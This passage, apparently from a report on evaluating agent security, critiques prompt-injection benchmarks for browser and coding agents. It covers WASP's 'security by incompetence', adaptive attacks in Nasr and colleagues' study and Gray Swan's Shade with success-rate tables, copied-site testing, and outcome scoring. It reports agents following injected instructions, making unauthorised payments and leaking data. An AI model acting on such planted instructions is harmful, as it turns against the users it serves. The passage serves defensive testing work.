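All of these attacks, except some of SecureWebArena's, involve hostile content that the agent meets during its task. A hostile site can also attack in other ways. According to Playtech's *Browserul care face totul în locul tău poate vedea totul despre tine*, the study *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* warns that delegating tasks to an agent radically changes the web's security rules. Playtech points out that phishing messages, fake shops and misleading buttons once had to fool a person, but now an agent stands between them and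 the user. A test that covered these threats would have to count a purchase from Guardio's fake Walmart shop as a successful attack, even though the shop contained no injection.

### Agents that are too weak to be dangerous

In WASP's tests of models from early 2025, agents began to follow the injected instruction in 16% to 86% of runs, depending on the model and setup, but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Many agents accepted the instruction but then got lost in the website's menus, which the WASP paper calls "security by incompetence".

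A benchmark that counts only completed attacks would give a good score to agents that go along with an attack but fail to complete it. A more capable model with the same judgement would score worse. In the AgentBait test, the agent did not refuse in more than a quarter of the failed attacks. Comparisons between defences have the same problem, because a defence that makes the agent less capable will stop some attacks by accident.

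Completion rates on ordinary tasks help show whether an agent resisted an attack or was merely unable to carry it out, as does a separate count of runs in which the agent noticed the attack and refused. Another approach, used in MicroNet, is to script the attacker's actions so that the result doesn't depend on the model's competence.

### Attackers that adapt to the defence

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist as developers train agents against it. A low attack success rate on an old set, such as WASP's original attacks, may mean only that the attacks are out of date.

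Nasr and colleagues made the most influential case against testing defences with fixed sets of attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero, and designed attacks for each one. Some attacks used the model's gradients, and others used reinforcement learning or an automated search that kept and varied the best attempts. The team also ran a competition for human attackers. Attack success rose above 90% for most of the defences.

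The 12 defences relied on added instructions, extra training or detectors. None used ordinary code to limit what the agent could do, as CaMeL and CELLMATE do, so the study does not show that such limits would also fail. An adaptive attacker facing them would have to look for wrong labels, loose policies or harmful actions that the limits allow.

Anthropic cites the study and agrees that fixed sets can give false confidence. It also argues that adaptive tests can overstate the danger, because the attacker practises on the test scenarios themselves and gets many attempts. A real attacker doesn't know exactly how the agent is set up, and repeated failures may attract attention. This argument is fair for a company's private agent but weaker for a consumer browser, because attackers can install the same product and practise unobserved, though they still won't know the victim's request or what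 is in the inbox.

Anthropic's later results support the findings of Nasr and colleagues. Anthropic used Shade, an adaptive attacker made by Gray Swan, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of it for longer and on more varied attacks.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with injection scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
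| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The two tests used the same Opus 5 but different attackers. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and less safe against the stronger Shade attacker. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker on Fable 5.1 came through the older model that takes over some requests. Even with scanning, the attacker succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios for each model.

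These were coding tasks, and Anthropic reports no browser test with the stronger attacker. In a 2025 browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with the best safeguards. Comparing these figures with the newer result of zero doesn't measure progress, because the attacker, the environments and the number of attempts all differ.

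### Copies of websites

Researchers use copied or simulated sites so that they can repeat a run exactly and so that a planted attack can't harm a stranger who visits the page. But a closed copy usually lacks the advertising systems, chat widgets and tracking scripts that change a live page from one visit to the next.

Testing on copies of websites affects some results more than others. A hostile comment on a copy of GitLab works much as it would on the real site, because the site's own server delivers it in both cases. An attack through an advertisement depends on what the advertising company allows, which frame the advertisement runs in and what other scripts do to the page. Iqbal's test pages for INTACT were saved copies, so they couldn't change while the planner worked, or detect an agent and show it different content.

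### Correct results from the wrong source

Most tests score the outcome of an agent's run. OpenAI, for instance, tested Astra on browser and office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. Under the default confirmation rules, 3.0% of Astra's runs had such an outcome, compared with 8.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For unauthorised transactions alone, Astra's rate was 4.3%.

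An outcome score doesn't show whether an agent got the right result for a bad reason. Suppose a user asks how long a shop accepts returns, and both the shop's policy and a customer's comment below the product say 30 days. An agent that answers "30 days" passes whichever text it used. If it used the comment, anyone who can post a comment can change its answer on other pages.

SecureWebArena comes closer by scoring the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. But a sound explanation can accompany a careless choice of source.

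Changing the page would give firmer evidence. A tester could leave the shop's policy at 30 days, edit the customer's comment to say 90 and run the task again. If the answer changes to 90, the agent was relying on the comment. The tester could do the same with a price, a payee or an email address, as long as the test specifies which source the agent should use.
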